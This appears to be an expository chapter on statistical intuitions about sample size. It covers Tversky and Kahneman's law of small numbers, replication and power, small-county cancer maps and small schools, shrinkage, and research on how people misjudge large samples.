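The last replication problem involves correlations. A researcher has measured 20 variables in 100 people, and 27 of the 190 correlations between variables are significant. These 27 have an average size of 0.31 and make theoretical sense. How many of them would be significant again in an exact replication with 40 people?

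The median answer was 18. With 40 people, a correlation has to be about 0.31 to be significant, which is the average size of the original 27. Only about half, 13 or 14, would be significant again even if every correlation came out the same. Most would come out smaller, because selecting the significant correlations favours those that chance had exaggerated. If none of the variables were related, 9 or 10 of the 190 correlations would still be expected to reach significance. Tversky and Kahneman considered 8 to 10 repeated results a generous estimate.

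The belief that small samples resemble their population does not fully explain this answer. Even if the correlations in a sample of 40 exactly matched those in the original 100, fewer than 18 would be significant. The psychologists seem to have expected significant correlations to stay significant in the smaller sample, although significance depends on the number of people tested as well as the size of the correlation.

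### Why experience does not correct the belief

Tversky and Kahneman doubted that research experience would help, even though researchers see their own results vary. Two studies always differ in something besides chance, such as the participants, the laboratory or the time of year, so a researcher can nearly always find an explanation for a discrepancy. People who attribute each chance difference to some cause never learn how large such differences are. Mathematical training didn't seem to help either, since the median answers at the two meetings were practically the same.

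A blog post, *“Belief in the law of small numbers” as a way to understand the continuing appeal of junk science* (2025), extends this argument to whole bodies of research. Researchers convinced that an effect is real expect every study to show it. They attribute failures to noise or special circumstances, without considering that the effect may sometimes be absent or reversed. On this account, belief in the law of small numbers can lead people either to defend a favoured finding or to judge a replication too harshly, depending on what they thought at the start.

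Tversky and Kahneman recommended that researchers calculate the power of a study before running it instead of relying on intuition. They expected researchers would often discover that the study was pointless without, say, four times as many subjects. They refused to believe that serious investigators would knowingly accept a 50 per cent risk of failing to confirm a true hypothesis.

Many investigators were taking that risk, knowingly or not. In 1962 the psychologist Jacob Cohen examined 70 studies from a leading journal and found that their average power was 18 per cent for small effects, 48 per cent for medium ones and 83 per cent for large ones (Bishop, Thompson and Parker, 2022, *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?*). Most effects in the field were small or medium. When Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer looked again 27 years later, power had not improved.

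### The reach of the questionnaire

The 84 psychologists were attendees at two meetings who agreed to answer, and Tversky and Kahneman did not claim that they were representative. Their median answer to the main question, 85 per cent, was so far from the correct one that a different audience would probably have shown the error too, but the exact figure deserves little weight. The questions were also hypothetical, and someone who guesses 85 per cent at a conference may still do the calculation when planning an experiment, although Cohen's figures suggest that many psychologists did not.

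A high answer could also come from misunderstanding significance rather than neglecting sample size. A z of 2.23 means that chance alone would produce a result at least this extreme, in either direction, 2.6 per cent of the time. People who misread this as a 97 per cent chance that the theory is right would expect a second success. Tversky and Kahneman used only one pair of sample sizes in the question, so their data cannot distinguish this misreading from neglect of sample size.

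In *Should we believe in the “belief in the law of small numbers?”* (Syed, 2023), the psychologist Moin Syed called the original paper "shockingly sparse" on its method, sample and findings, and wrote that to his knowledge nobody had replicated it. He was introducing a replication that Hong and Feldman had planned as a registered report, in which a journal or reviewing body approves the method before the researchers collect any data. The plan received approval on 19 June 2023, and Hong and Feldman intended to begin collecting data within days. They appear to have published no results by December 2026.

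They planned to reword seven of the 1971 problems in plainer language and give them to American online workers instead of psychologists. According to their *Reply to PCIRR decision letter #410*, they dropped the question about the t of 2.46 because it was hard to reword for people without statistical training. Some participants would see the original sample sizes, and others would see them multiplied by ten or a hundred. In their *Reply to PCIRR 2nd revise and resubmit decision letter*, Hong and Feldman explain that a belief in the law of small numbers predicts the same answers in all three versions. If people instead have the intuition that Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer described, their answers should change with sample size.

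That comparison may not work for the main question. The chance of a second significant result depends on the first z and on the ratio of the two sample sizes, which Hong and Feldman kept constant. If the first z is 2.23 in every version, the right answer is about 48 per cent whether the samples are 20 and 10 or 2,000 and 1,000. Participants were therefore not wrong to give the same answer in every version.

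The change of participants also matters. Rao (2023), in *Stage 1 Review*, a referee's report on the plan, preferred a sample of laypeople but warned that the new wording altered some problems. Confidence that one can repeat one's own difficult experiment differs from confidence that a stranger can repeat theirs. The online workers' answers will test how widely the belief is held, and only indirectly whether trained researchers hold it.

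### A training game with growing samples

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that it might help statistics students to draw repeated samples of a given size and watch how much the samples varied, with no opportunity to invent causes. They were far from certain that this would work. Half a century later, Bishop and colleagues tried something similar with 100 participants who had studied life or social sciences for at least a term.

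In their game, each trial displayed two groups of data points, one from an imaginary treatment and one from a control condition. The treatment raised scores by 0.3 standard deviations on half the trials and had no effect on the rest. The display began with 10 data points in each group and doubled every two seconds until it reached 320. Participants could decide at any moment whether the treatment had an effect, or wait for more data. They won four points for a right answer and lost four for a wrong one, with a bonus for answering as soon as the evidence was strong. These points were converted into money.

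Waiting was worthwhile because larger samples were more likely to reveal the real effect. A one-tailed test would detect it about 16 per cent of the time with 10 points per group, 60 per cent with 80 and 98 per cent with 320. After each of the 80 trials, participants learned whether they had been right.

They took a quiz before and after the game, with six questions on basic probability and six on sample size. Before training, they answered on average fewer than two of the six sample-size questions correctly, while guessing among the four options would have produced one and a half. Twenty per cent got none right. On a question modelled on the hospital problem, half the participants answered that sample size made no difference.

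People clearly got better at the game between the first and last blocks of 20 trials. Of the 98 people in the main analysis, 37 said they had learned to wait for larger samples, and they earned more than the others. Scores on the sample-size quiz did not improve. Those 37 averaged 2.3 correct answers before the game and 1.9 after it, while the others went from 1.5 to 1.6. People who learned more in the game did no better on the second quiz than people who learned less.

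The experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. Bishop and colleagues had simulated their analysis in advance. If a third of the participants learned from the game and each answered one more quiz question correctly, the analysis had only a 48 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. If they each answered two more correctly, the chance was 95 per cent. The results are therefore good evidence against a large benefit.

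Simple neglect of sample size did not explain some of the wrong answers. Two problems were worded identically except for the sample size, which was too small to settle the matter in one and large enough, at 160, in the other. Participants often asked for more data when they did not need it. They seem to have known that more data are better but not how much is enough, which a researcher needs to know to plan a study.

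Bishop and colleagues think the training was too short and its connection to the quiz too unclear. They recommend adding explicit instruction to the simulations and asking people to simulate the problem they have just answered. They also suggest a source of confusion that representativeness does not explain, which is that students learn early that the expected average does not depend on sample size, but learn only later, if at all, that its variability does. Other training has had more success. Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge reported in 2021 that people became more cautious about generalising from a few cases after direct instruction, after playing a game, or even after watching someone else play it. However, their questions concerned broad judgments, such as whether a girl who scores twice in her first soccer match will be her team's top scorer, and did not require a sense of how power depends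 on sample size.

### Larger samples since the replication crisis

Psychologists' attitudes to sample size have changed since about 2012, when a series of failed replications reduced confidence in the field. *Challenging the N-Heuristic* describes a survey in which 215 psychological scientists rated nine features of a study as predictors of whether it would replicate, and they rated large samples highest. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* reports an experiment in which people with doctorates gave an average confidence rating of 70 to findings from large samples and 43 to findings from small ones. Unlike the 1971 respondents, each participant saw both kinds of study, which makes the difference in size hard to overlook.

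Samples have grown as well. Bogdan examined about 240,000 psychology articles from 2004 to 2024 for *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (2025). He reports in *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, written for the Association for Psychological Science, that the median sample in social psychology stayed around 80 to 100 participants for much of the decade to 2014 and has since risen to about 250. Samples in cognitive, developmental and clinical psychology are 50 to 100 per cent larger than a decade ago. Fewer results now only just reach statistical significance in every branch of the field.

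For an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, the size in the training game, a comparison of two equal groups has about 30 per cent power with 90 people in total and 66 per cent with 250. That is a large improvement, but the larger study would still miss the effect about one time in three. Progress is slower where data are expensive to collect. *Variability in Preprocessing and Analysis of the Error‐Related Negativity*, a review of research on the brain's electrical response to mistakes, gives a recent median of 115 people for studies that compare individuals. A sample of that size would detect a correlation of about 0.2, which is typical in research on individual differences, 57 per cent of the time.

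Larger replications also suggest that the 1971 estimate of 48 per cent was optimistic. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to repeat 274 findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The replications had a median power of 99.6 per cent to detect effects of the original size, so nearly all should have succeeded if the published effects had been accurate. Only 49 per cent of the papers replicated, by the usual standard of a significant result in the same direction. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was inevitable because the researchers chose only positive results to repeat.

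The calculation of 47 per cent used the effect measured in the first experiment as the true effect. If the true effect were only two fifths as large, matching the fall from 0.25 to 0.10, ten more subjects would give a significant result about 16 per cent of the time.

Shrinking effects also complicate the advice to compute power. More researchers now follow that advice. *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices* covers 903 articles in 24 psychology journals, and the share reporting a power calculation rose from 10 per cent in 2015 and 2016 to 30 per cent in 2020 and 2021. Several of the journals had begun to require authors to justify their sample sizes. But the calculation depends on an assumed effect size, which researchers often take from published studies. A researcher who expects a correlation of 0.25 needs about 123 people for 80 per cent power. If the true correlation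 is 0.10, a study of that size has about 20 per cent power, and reaching 80 per cent would take about 780 people.

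## Extreme rates in small counties and small schools

Researchers can choose their sample sizes, but anyone who ranks counties or schools by a rate or an average has to compare samples of very different sizes. The hospital question stated the sizes of both hospitals. Maps and league tables usually leave size out, so readers have to think of it themselves.

### Kidney cancer by county

Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, describes a map of kidney-cancer rates in United States counties. The counties in the lowest tenth and those in the highest tenth are both mostly rural and in the Midwest, South and West, and the two kinds are often next to each other. Wainer explains both groups by their small populations. The equation in his title is the standard error, σ/√n, which is larger when n is smaller. A reader who saw only one group might instead credit clean air and fresh food for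 the low rates, or blame poverty, fatty food and a lack of good doctors for the high ones.

Suppose the true rate is one case per 10,000 people everywhere. The expected number of cases in a county of 1,000 people is then 0.1. About 90 per cent of such counties have no cases, so they rank lowest. The rest have at least one, so their rate is at least ten times the true one. In a county of a million people, the expected number is 100. For rare events, the number of cases typically differs from the expected number by about the square root of that number. Here that is ten cases, so the county's rate typically differs from the true rate by about 10 per cent. Small counties will therefore have both the highest and the lowest rates, even though everyone faces the same risk.

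Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, simulated kidney-cancer cases across the United States. They gave each of 3,082 counties a true rate drawn at random around an average of 4.65 per 100,000, so the true rates had no regional pattern. The counties in the top tenth by observed rate had an expected average population of 16,000, compared with 80,000 for all counties. Many of these high-rate counties were in the Mountain and Plains states, as on an earlier map of real kidney-cancer deaths.

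A single case could determine whether a small county ranked in the top tenth. The cutoff was 11.2 cases per 100,000, so a county of 8,900 people needed one case to reach it, while a county of 9,000 needed two. Under the model's assumptions, the smaller county had a 34 per cent chance of reaching the cutoff and the larger one had a 7 per cent chance.

Gelman (2005) wrote on his blog that most of his students get the cancer example wrong every year. Price commented that most people know that small samples vary more but recognise the effect only when someone points it out. The squash players in Kahneman and Tversky's example did much the same.

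### Small schools at both ends of the table

In the late 1990s the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation began paying for small high schools across the United States. It had granted about $647 million for this purpose by 2005, according to *Can Small High Schools of Choice Improve Educational Prospects for Disadvantaged Students?* (Bloom and Unterman, 2014). Wainer's larger figure, $1.7 billion by 2001, covers the foundation's grants to education projects in general. The Carnegie Corporation, the Annenberg Foundation and the federal Department of Education also supported smaller schools, and cities including New York, Chicago and Seattle opened new ones or split up large ones.

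One argument for the policy was that small schools were overrepresented among the best performers. Wainer and Harris Zwerling examined this using fifth-grade test scores from 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the 50 highest-scoring schools were among the 50 smallest. If size made no difference, the expected number would be 1.5. But nine of the 50 lowest-scoring schools were also among the smallest. Across all the schools, fifth-grade scores had no apparent relation to enrolment. In the eleventh grade, larger schools did better on average, which Wainer attributes to their wider range of courses and specialist teachers.

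North Carolina gave an award each year to its 25 most improved schools. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, found that 27.7 per cent of the smallest tenth of elementary schools won it at least once in four years, compared with 1.2 per cent of the largest tenth. The state also sent assistance teams to its weakest schools, and all but one of the elementary schools that received a team were in the smallest 40 per cent. Average gains in maths did not differ significantly with school size, but their variance was more than four times as large among the smallest tenth of schools as among the largest tenth.

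The samples behind such rankings are often small. The median American elementary school had 69 pupils in each grade. Kane and Staiger calculated that the 95 per cent confidence interval for such a school's average score ran from about the 25th to the 75th percentile of schools its size. In 1999 Provincetown recorded the greatest improvement in Massachusetts, and the *Boston Globe* published a long article on how the town had changed its teaching. The number of pupils tested, 22, appeared only in the detailed table of results.

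Improvements like this tend not to last. In North Carolina, the yearly change in a school's fourth-grade maths score had a correlation of −0.37 with the following year's change. If scores were pure noise, the correlation would be −0.5, so about three quarters of the variance in these changes was temporary. After a lucky year, a school's expected score is its usual one, not a lower one to make up for the luck, though the decline can look like chance correcting itself. The correlation is negative because the lucky year's score is both the end of one change and the start of the next.

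In 2001 the United States House and Senate passed versions of the No Child Left Behind Act that required schools to improve every year or face sanctions. The requirement overlooked how much a school's results vary by chance. North Carolina's schools had improved greatly in the late 1990s, when the share of pupils proficient in maths rose from 55 to 70 per cent in five years. Yet only 11 per cent of the schools had improved in maths in every one of those years, and fewer than 2 per cent had improved in both maths and reading. All the others would have failed the requirement. Congress rewrote the provision after an early analysis gave similar results for the whole country.

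Random variation helps a school reach a very high target but can make it miss an easy one. To win an award in California, a school had to meet a target that most schools exceeded, and every sizeable ethnic or low-income group within the school had to meet its own target. Each extra group was another small sample that could fall short by bad luck. Among the smallest fifth of elementary schools, racially uniform schools were nearly twice as likely to win an award as diverse ones, although the diverse schools had improved slightly more.

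### New York's admission lotteries

Wainer concluded that donors had spent more than a billion dollars on a theory based on ignorance of the equation, "in effect serving only to increase variation". His data do not support such a strong conclusion. They show that a list of top schools is no evidence that small schools are better, but they do not show that small schools have no benefit. His comparison of average scores does not settle this, because small and large schools may have different kinds of pupils.

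Supporters also had other reasons. Bloom and Unterman cite studies that linked small schools to better attendance and graduation after adjusting for known differences between pupils. However, *Smaller Not Necessarily Better, School-Size Study Concludes* (Viadero, 2006) describes a national study led by Barbara Schneider that raised doubts about the policy. None of these adjustments could rule out unmeasured differences, such as pupils' motivation or parents' involvement.

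New York City's admission system made a better test possible. Between 2002 and 2008 the city closed 31 large failing high schools and opened more than 200 small ones. More than 100 of the small schools did not select pupils by academic record. Pupils listed up to 12 high schools in order of preference, and a computer assigned the places. When a small school had too many applicants with the same priority, the computer chose among them at random. The winners and losers of these lotteries therefore differed only by chance.

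Bloom and Unterman, of the research organisation MDRC, followed 12,130 pupils from 192 lotteries for 84 schools. Some losers got into another small school further down their list, so simply comparing winners and losers would understate the effect of attending one. To correct for this, they essentially divided the difference in graduation rates between the two groups by the difference in the share of pupils who enrolled in a small school. If winning raised enrolment by 50 percentage points and graduation by 5, for example, the estimated effect of enrolling would be 10 points.

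They found that enrolling in a small school raised the four-year graduation rate by 9.5 percentage points, from 60.9 to 70.4 per cent. The estimates for the three yearly intakes were 8.3, 11.2 and 9.5 points. About 19 per cent of the original pupils were missing from the follow-up, but counting all of them as non-graduates reduced the estimate only to 8.5 points. The share of pupils ready for college-level English rose by 6.8 points, but the share ready for college-level maths did not change.

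This is strong evidence that these schools helped their pupils to graduate, but weaker evidence that their size was the reason. They had about 110 new ninth-graders each, compared with 467 in the schools that the comparison pupils attended, but they also differed in many other ways. They received start-up money, and their founders had to win a competition with detailed proposals. Many of the schools had outside partners and regular meetings between teachers and small groups of pupils. Their pupils had slightly better-prepared classmates but less experienced teachers. Chalkbeat's *Report finds lasting graduation rate gains at city's small schools* (2012) noted that an earlier MDRC report did not conclude that size alone made the difference. Another study, which used the distance from pupils' homes to the nearest small school, suggested that small schools New York had opened in the 1990s lowered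 graduation rates, while those opened after 2002 raised them. The lottery results also apply only to schools popular enough to need a lottery.

The Gates Foundation had already moved away from splitting up large high schools in 2005, because its education staff had decided that better teaching and district-wide reform should come first. The benefits in New York later extended to college, but not clearly beyond it. MDRC's *Long-Term Findings Show New York City's Small High Schools Boost Postsecondary Enrollment* (2026) reports a rise of 9.5 percentage points in enrolment after high school. Unterman and Shih (2026), in *Enduring Success*, found that the share of pupils who earned a four-year degree rose by 2.5 points, with no effect on employment or earnings.

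### Funnel plots

A funnel plot graphs each unit's rate against its size, with lines marking the range expected from chance alone at each size. The lines are far apart for small units and close together for large ones, so they form a funnel. For an average, 95 per cent limits lie about two standard errors on either side of the overall figure. The table gives the equivalent limits for a disease with a true rate of one in 10,000.

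| Population | Expected cases | Cases within the limits | Observed rate, as a multiple of the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 4 to 17 | 0.4 to 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 81 to 120 | 0.81 to 1.2 |

A county of 10,000 people with three times the true rate is therefore unremarkable, while a county of a million with 1.3 times the rate deserves investigation. With about 3,000 counties, chance alone could still put as many as 150 outside 95% limits, so a search for unusual counties needs wider limits.

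For centuries, England's Royal Mint allowed far too much error in the weight of its coins when it tested them in batches. Inspectors weighed batches of, say, 100 coins and, according to Wainer, allowed the total to be wrong by one part in 400, the same fraction as for a single coin. The allowance for 100 coins was therefore 100 times the allowance for one, but if the errors in individual coins are independent, the typical error in the total is only ten times that of one coin. The loose limit let the mint produce too many heavy coins, which someone could pick out, melt down and recast at the proper weight for a profit.

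Limits of this kind also guard against the opposite mistake of blaming chance for every extreme result in a small place. Wainer's own article probably contains an example. The insurer Allstate ranked the 200 largest American cities by drivers' average number of years between accidents, and none of the ten largest cities was among the ten safest or the ten least safe. Wainer presents this as another effect of sample size, but it would happen about a third of the time even if size had nothing to do with the ranking. Philadelphia also missed being among the ten least safe by a tenth of a year.

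The differences between cities were also too large for chance to be a good explanation. Drivers in Newark averaged five years between accidents. If the usual interval is ten years and Allstate insured only 1,000 drivers there, the expected number of accidents in a year would be 100, with a typical deviation of about ten. A five-year interval implies about 200 accidents, far more than chance would plausibly produce. Traffic is a more plausible cause, since Newark, Jersey City, Elizabeth and Paterson, all in the same crowded corner of New Jersey, were among the ten least safe cities.

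A result outside the limits may still be unimportant. Gelman and Price point out that in a very large county, even a small difference from the average will be statistically significant. In a county of ten million people, a rate 7 per cent above the average would fall outside the 95 per cent limits in the example above.

### Shrinkage

A funnel plot helps to identify unusual units but does not estimate their true rates. For that, statisticians use shrinkage, in which they move each observed rate towards the overall average, and move it further when the sample is smaller. In Gelman and Price's model of kidney cancer, the estimate for a county is

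(20 + cases) / (430,000 + population).

This amounts to adding 430,000 imaginary people, 20 of whom have the disease, to every county. They chose these figures to match the average true rate and how much the true rates were thought to vary. If true rates varied less, both figures would be larger and the estimates would move closer to the average.

A county of 1,000 people with one case has an observed rate of 100 per 100,000, but its shrunken estimate is 4.87. With no cases the estimate would be 4.64, so one case barely changes it. A county of a million people with 93 cases has an observed rate of 9.3 per 100,000, twice the average, and a shrunken estimate of 7.9. The larger county's estimate stays much closer to its observed rate because it has more data.

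The same method works for schools. Kane and Staiger estimated that 56 per cent of the variance in average gains among the smallest fifth of North Carolina's schools came from sampling and other temporary causes, against 34 per cent among the largest fifth. If a school's gain is ten points above average, the best estimate of its lasting advantage is therefore about 4.4 points for a small school and 6.6 for a large one. In *Improving School Accountability Measures* (2001), they found that estimates adjusted in this way predicted performance much better than a single year's average. A simple average of several years' results gave more than half of that improvement in most cases.

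Shrinkage makes individual estimates more accurate on average, but ranking counties by their shrunken rates favors large ones. Gelman and Price found that the counties in the top tenth had an expected average population of 190,000, more than twice the national average. A county of 1,000 people needs two cases to get into that group, which would happen only about once in 250 times even if its true risk were double the average. Ryder, in *Reproducing the kidney cancer example from BDA*, applied a similar formula to real deaths from the 1980s and found Florida and New England prominent among the highest rates. Those places may have had more kidney cancer, but their larger populations also made it easier for them to rank high.

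Gelman and Price propose drawing several maps. For each one, a computer picks a plausible true rate for every county, given the data and the model. Patterns that appear on most of the maps are likely to be real, while those that appear on only some are uncertain. Gelman and Price thought most audiences would find this confusing, but they knew of no satisfactory way to make a single map for general use. This problem matters in practice for radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. In a survey of the mid-Atlantic states, officials tested as many as 261 homes in some counties and only one in others. Much of West Virginia had few tests, so a map of shrunken estimates would make its counties look alike and close to average. A health department that relied on the map could overlook counties with high radon levels.

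## Urns and a thousand coin flips: how people judge large samples

Most of the errors in the earlier cases come from trusting small samples too much. People can also trust large samples too little, and they tend to make both mistakes in a problem that Kahneman and Tversky devised in the early 1970s.

An urn holds many red and white balls, two thirds of them one colour and one third the other. One person draws 5 balls and gets 4 red and 1 white. Another draws 20 balls and gets 12 red and 8 white. Which of them should be more confident that the urn is mostly red, and what odds should each give?

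The correct odds are 8 to 1 for the first person and 16 to 1 for the second, but according to Tversky and Kahneman, most people think the first person has much stronger evidence.

### The lead of red over white

Suppose the urn was equally likely to be mostly red or mostly white. Two thirds of draws from a mostly red urn are red, compared with one third from a mostly white one, so each red ball doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red. Each white ball halves them. After r red balls and w white ones, the odds are

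2^(r − w) to 1.

Red leads by three in the sample of 5, which gives odds of 2³ = 8 to 1, and by four in the sample of 20, which gives odds of 2⁴ = 16 to 1. A draw of 102 red balls and 98 white ones would also give odds of 16 to 1, although only 51% of those balls are red.

The lead equals the number of balls drawn times the difference between the shares of red and white. The lead is 5 × 0.6 = 3 for the smaller sample and 20 × 0.2 = 4 for the larger one. Someone who looks only at the proportions compares 0.6 with 0.2 without multiplying by the sample size.

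People also give odds that are far too cautious. Psychologists call this conservatism, meaning that people change their beliefs less than the evidence justifies. Ward Edwards and his colleagues found it in experiments in the 1960s, in which people revised their estimates as data came in. This finding seems hard to reconcile with how much the 84 psychologists expected from ten more subjects.

### Strength and weight

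Tversky and a former student, Dale Griffin, published an explanation for both findings in 1992. They distinguished the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, from its weight, meaning how much data supports it or how reliable it is. In a letter of recommendation, the strength is the warmth of the praise and the weight is the credibility of the writer. As Tversky (1992) summarised the theory in *Decision Under Conflict*, people focus on strength and pay too little attention to weight, so they are overconfident when a strong result rests on little data and underconfident when a weak result rests on a lot.

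In one experiment, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin on its edge. They knew that the coin landed on one side three times in five, but not which side. They saw 12 sets of results, all with more heads than tails, and estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads. The most accurate student would win $20. A manuscript in *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990), an earlier report with the same title, includes the students' median answers.

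| Lead of heads | Correct probability | 3 spins | 5 spins | 9 spins | 17 spins | 33 spins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 63% | 60% | 55% | 54.5% | |
| 3 | 77% | 85% | 80% | 67% | 59.5% | |
| 5 | 88% | | 92.5% | 77% | 64.5% | 60% |

As with the urn, only the lead matters, so the answers within each row should be the same, but they fall as the number of spins rises. With a lead of five, the students were too confident after 5 spins and much too cautious after 33.

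The students did not ignore sample size completely. When the spins went from 2 heads in 3 to 6 heads in 9, which is the same proportion, their median answer rose from 63 to 67 per cent, while the correct probability rises from 60 to 77. From all 12 sets, Tversky and Griffin estimated that strength had nearly six times as much influence as sample size, although the two should have counted equally. By their estimate, doubling the number of spins at the same proportion raised the logarithm of the odds by about 12 per cent, when it should have doubled it. There were only 16 students, but the pattern in their answers is very regular.

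The theory explains why Edwards found people cautious while Tversky and Kahneman found them overconfident. Edwards typically gave people large samples with moderate proportions, while the 84 psychologists judged fairly strong effects in small samples.

People also neglect the size of a sample they are trying to predict. In another of Tversky and Griffin's experiments, 85 students chose between two bets. In the first, a class of 100 has a majority of women, and the student wins if a random sample of 10 does too. In the second, the sample has a majority of women, and the student wins if the whole class does. Seventy-two per cent preferred the first bet. Tversky and Griffin treated the bets as equally good, because each requires the class and the sample to have the same majority. The second is slightly better, because a sample of 10 is more likely to split evenly than a class of 100, and the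 second bet rules out an even split in the sample.

Kunda and Nisbett had found something similar in 1986 when they asked people about two pupils' spelling tests. Sixty-nine per cent expected 20 past tests to give better predictions than one, but only 19 per cent expected it to be easier to predict who would do better over 20 future tests than on one.

### A million sets of coin flips

The urn and spun-coin problems test how people infer a source from a sample. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2018) instead asked what samples people expect from a source they already know. They recruited 104 customers at a food court in Pittsburgh and, in a second experiment, 308 undergraduates at Berkeley.

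The researchers told participants that a computer had simulated a million sets of ten fair-coin flips and a million sets of a thousand. The Berkeley students also answered questions about a million sets of a million flips. In the main questions, participants estimated the percentage of sets in which the number of heads fell within each of several ranges. More accurate answers improved their chances of winning cash, but only slightly. At Berkeley, a perfect answer to one of these questions was worth about a cent more than a typical one.

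A thousand flips of a fair coin give between 469 and 531 heads about 95 per cent of the time. The table compares some of the average answers with the true figures.

| Flips in each set | Number of heads | True percentage of sets | Food-court customers | Berkeley students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 to 3 | 17 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 | 4 | 21 | 22 | 18 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 28 | 32 |
| 10 | 6 | 21 | 18 | 18 |
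| 10 | 7 to 10 | 17 | 14 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 481 to 519 | 78 | 36 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 451 to 549 | 99.8 | 40 | 41 |

Participants' answers for ten flips are close to the true probabilities, though somewhat too high for exactly five heads, but their answers for a thousand flips are far off. They thought that about 60 per cent of sets of a thousand would have at most 450 heads or at least 550, when fewer than one set in 500 does. They gave the remaining 40 per cent to the range from 451 to 549, which would be about right for the chance of getting between 45 and 55 per cent heads in 30 flips.

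In 1972 Kahneman and Tversky found that people gave nearly the same distribution of percentages whether samples had 10, 100 or 1,000 members, just as they did with average heights. Benjamin and colleagues largely replicated this and extended it to samples of a million.

Benjamin, Rabin and the economist Collin Raymond named this error "non-belief in the law of large numbers". It is the failure to appreciate that a large random sample will almost certainly resemble its population closely. This error may affect how people invest. Suppose a bet wins two dollars or loses one, with equal chances. Someone who takes it 100 times will lose money overall only if they win 33 times or fewer, and the probability of that is about 0.04 per cent. People who think large samples often differ greatly from the expected proportion will overestimate this risk. Benartzi and Thaler reported evidence in 1999 that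 people overestimate the chance of losing money on repeated gambles and long-term investments, and so invest too cautiously.

### How the ranges affect the answers

The answers also depend on how a question divides the outcomes. The chance of exactly five heads in ten flips is 25 per cent. On average, the food-court customers put it at 39 per cent when they considered that outcome alone, 36 per cent when the question divided the outcomes into three ranges, 28 per cent with five ranges and 20 per cent with eleven. The Berkeley students' answers fell less, from 34 to 28 per cent.

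People spread their percentages too evenly over whatever ranges they are given, which Benjamin and colleagues call a bin effect. They did this even in a practice question about the American population. The two groups of participants put the share of non-Hispanic white people at 37 and 43 per cent, when the census figure was 64 per cent, and the share of Native Americans at 7 and 4 per cent, when it was 0.7 per cent.

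This habit alone could make people overestimate rare outcomes. To rule it out, Benjamin and colleagues divided the thousand flips into five ranges with nearly equal probabilities. Spreading percentages too evenly would then bring the answers closer to the truth, so any large error must have another cause.

| Number of heads in 1,000 | True percentage of sets | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 487 | 21.5 | 26 |
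| 488 to 496 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 497 to 503 | 18 | 21 |
| 504 to 512 | 20 | 13.5 |
| 513 to 1,000 | 21.5 | 27 |

Participants still assigned too much probability to both ends of the distribution, as non-belief in the law of large numbers predicts. They also assigned too much to the middle, an error called exact representativeness, in which people expect a sample to match the true proportion almost perfectly. About half the participants made the first error and about half made the second, but only 5 per cent made both.

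The results for a million flips were similar but less consistent. When Benjamin and colleagues split the outcomes into three equally likely ranges, the average answers were almost exactly right. But only 14 per cent of the students gave the three ranges roughly equal percentages. Forty-four per cent gave the middle range more than either end, and another 44 per cent gave both ends more than the middle.

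So people do overestimate large deviations, but it is hard to say by how much. The answers for the five nearly equal ranges imply that the number of heads in a thousand flips typically differs from 500 by about 20, close to the true figure of 16. The answers about 451 to 549 heads imply a typical difference of more than 90. Bin effects must explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. Ten heads in ten flips is about as unlikely as 450 heads or fewer in a thousand. When Benjamin and colleagues asked separately about each of the most extreme results for ten flips, the Berkeley students' average answers were no higher than about 4 per cent, compared with roughly 30 per cent for 450 heads or fewer.

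### Too little variation and too much

The same participants expected too much balance when they judged flips one at a time. For sets of ten flips, the Berkeley students put the chance of another head at 45 per cent on average after one head and 35 per cent after nine in a row. The median answer was always the correct 50 per cent, and 44 per cent of the students gave that answer for every streak. Two thirds of the others never gave an answer above 50 per cent.

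People therefore seem to expect too little variation in small samples, as the law of small numbers predicts, and too much in large ones. These errors could both arise if people expect a proportion to vary by about the same amount whatever the sample size. The true variation shrinks as samples grow. The share of heads typically differs from half by about 16 percentage points in 10 flips, but by only 0.05 points in a million. A fixed estimate of the variation will be too low for very short sequences, too high for very long ones and about right somewhere in between.

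In these experiments, people's estimates of variation were about right for ten flips. People underestimate variation in shorter sequences. Rapoport and Budescu's participants, for example, invented too few triplets of identical outcomes.

This explanation accounts for the overall pattern, but the individual answers are inconsistent with one another. Someone who thinks a tail is about twice as likely as a head after nine heads should also think that nine heads followed by a tail is about twice as common as ten heads. If that person expects balance, each of the nine other orders with nine heads and one tail should seem at least as common, so sets with nine heads should seem at least 20 times as common as sets with ten. The true ratio is 10. Participants' direct estimates gave ratios of only 2.3 at the food court and 1.6 at Berkeley.

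The Berkeley students were also inconsistent about flips picked at random from a set of a million. If five of these were heads, the students put the chance that a sixth would be heads at 40 per cent on average. Models such as Rabin's urn predict this compensation only between flips that are close together. People who think a set of a million flips can easily be lopsided should put the chance above 50 per cent, since five random heads would suggest that the set contains more heads than tails. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that no consistent theory of the coin, however mistaken, could produce all of these answers.

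The two errors do not clearly occur in the same people either. The correlation between the strength of a person's gambler's fallacy and how much they overestimated the chance of very extreme results in a thousand flips was 0.26 at the food court and 0.09 at Berkeley.

### Weak and strong signals

Conservatism may have seemed more universal than it is because of the experiments researchers chose to run. Benjamin (2019) surveyed 21 papers with about 500 experimental conditions and concluded that people mostly underreact to evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that in every condition where participants saw a single draw, the draw pointed to the right answer at least 60 per cent of the time, so hardly anyone had tested weaker evidence.

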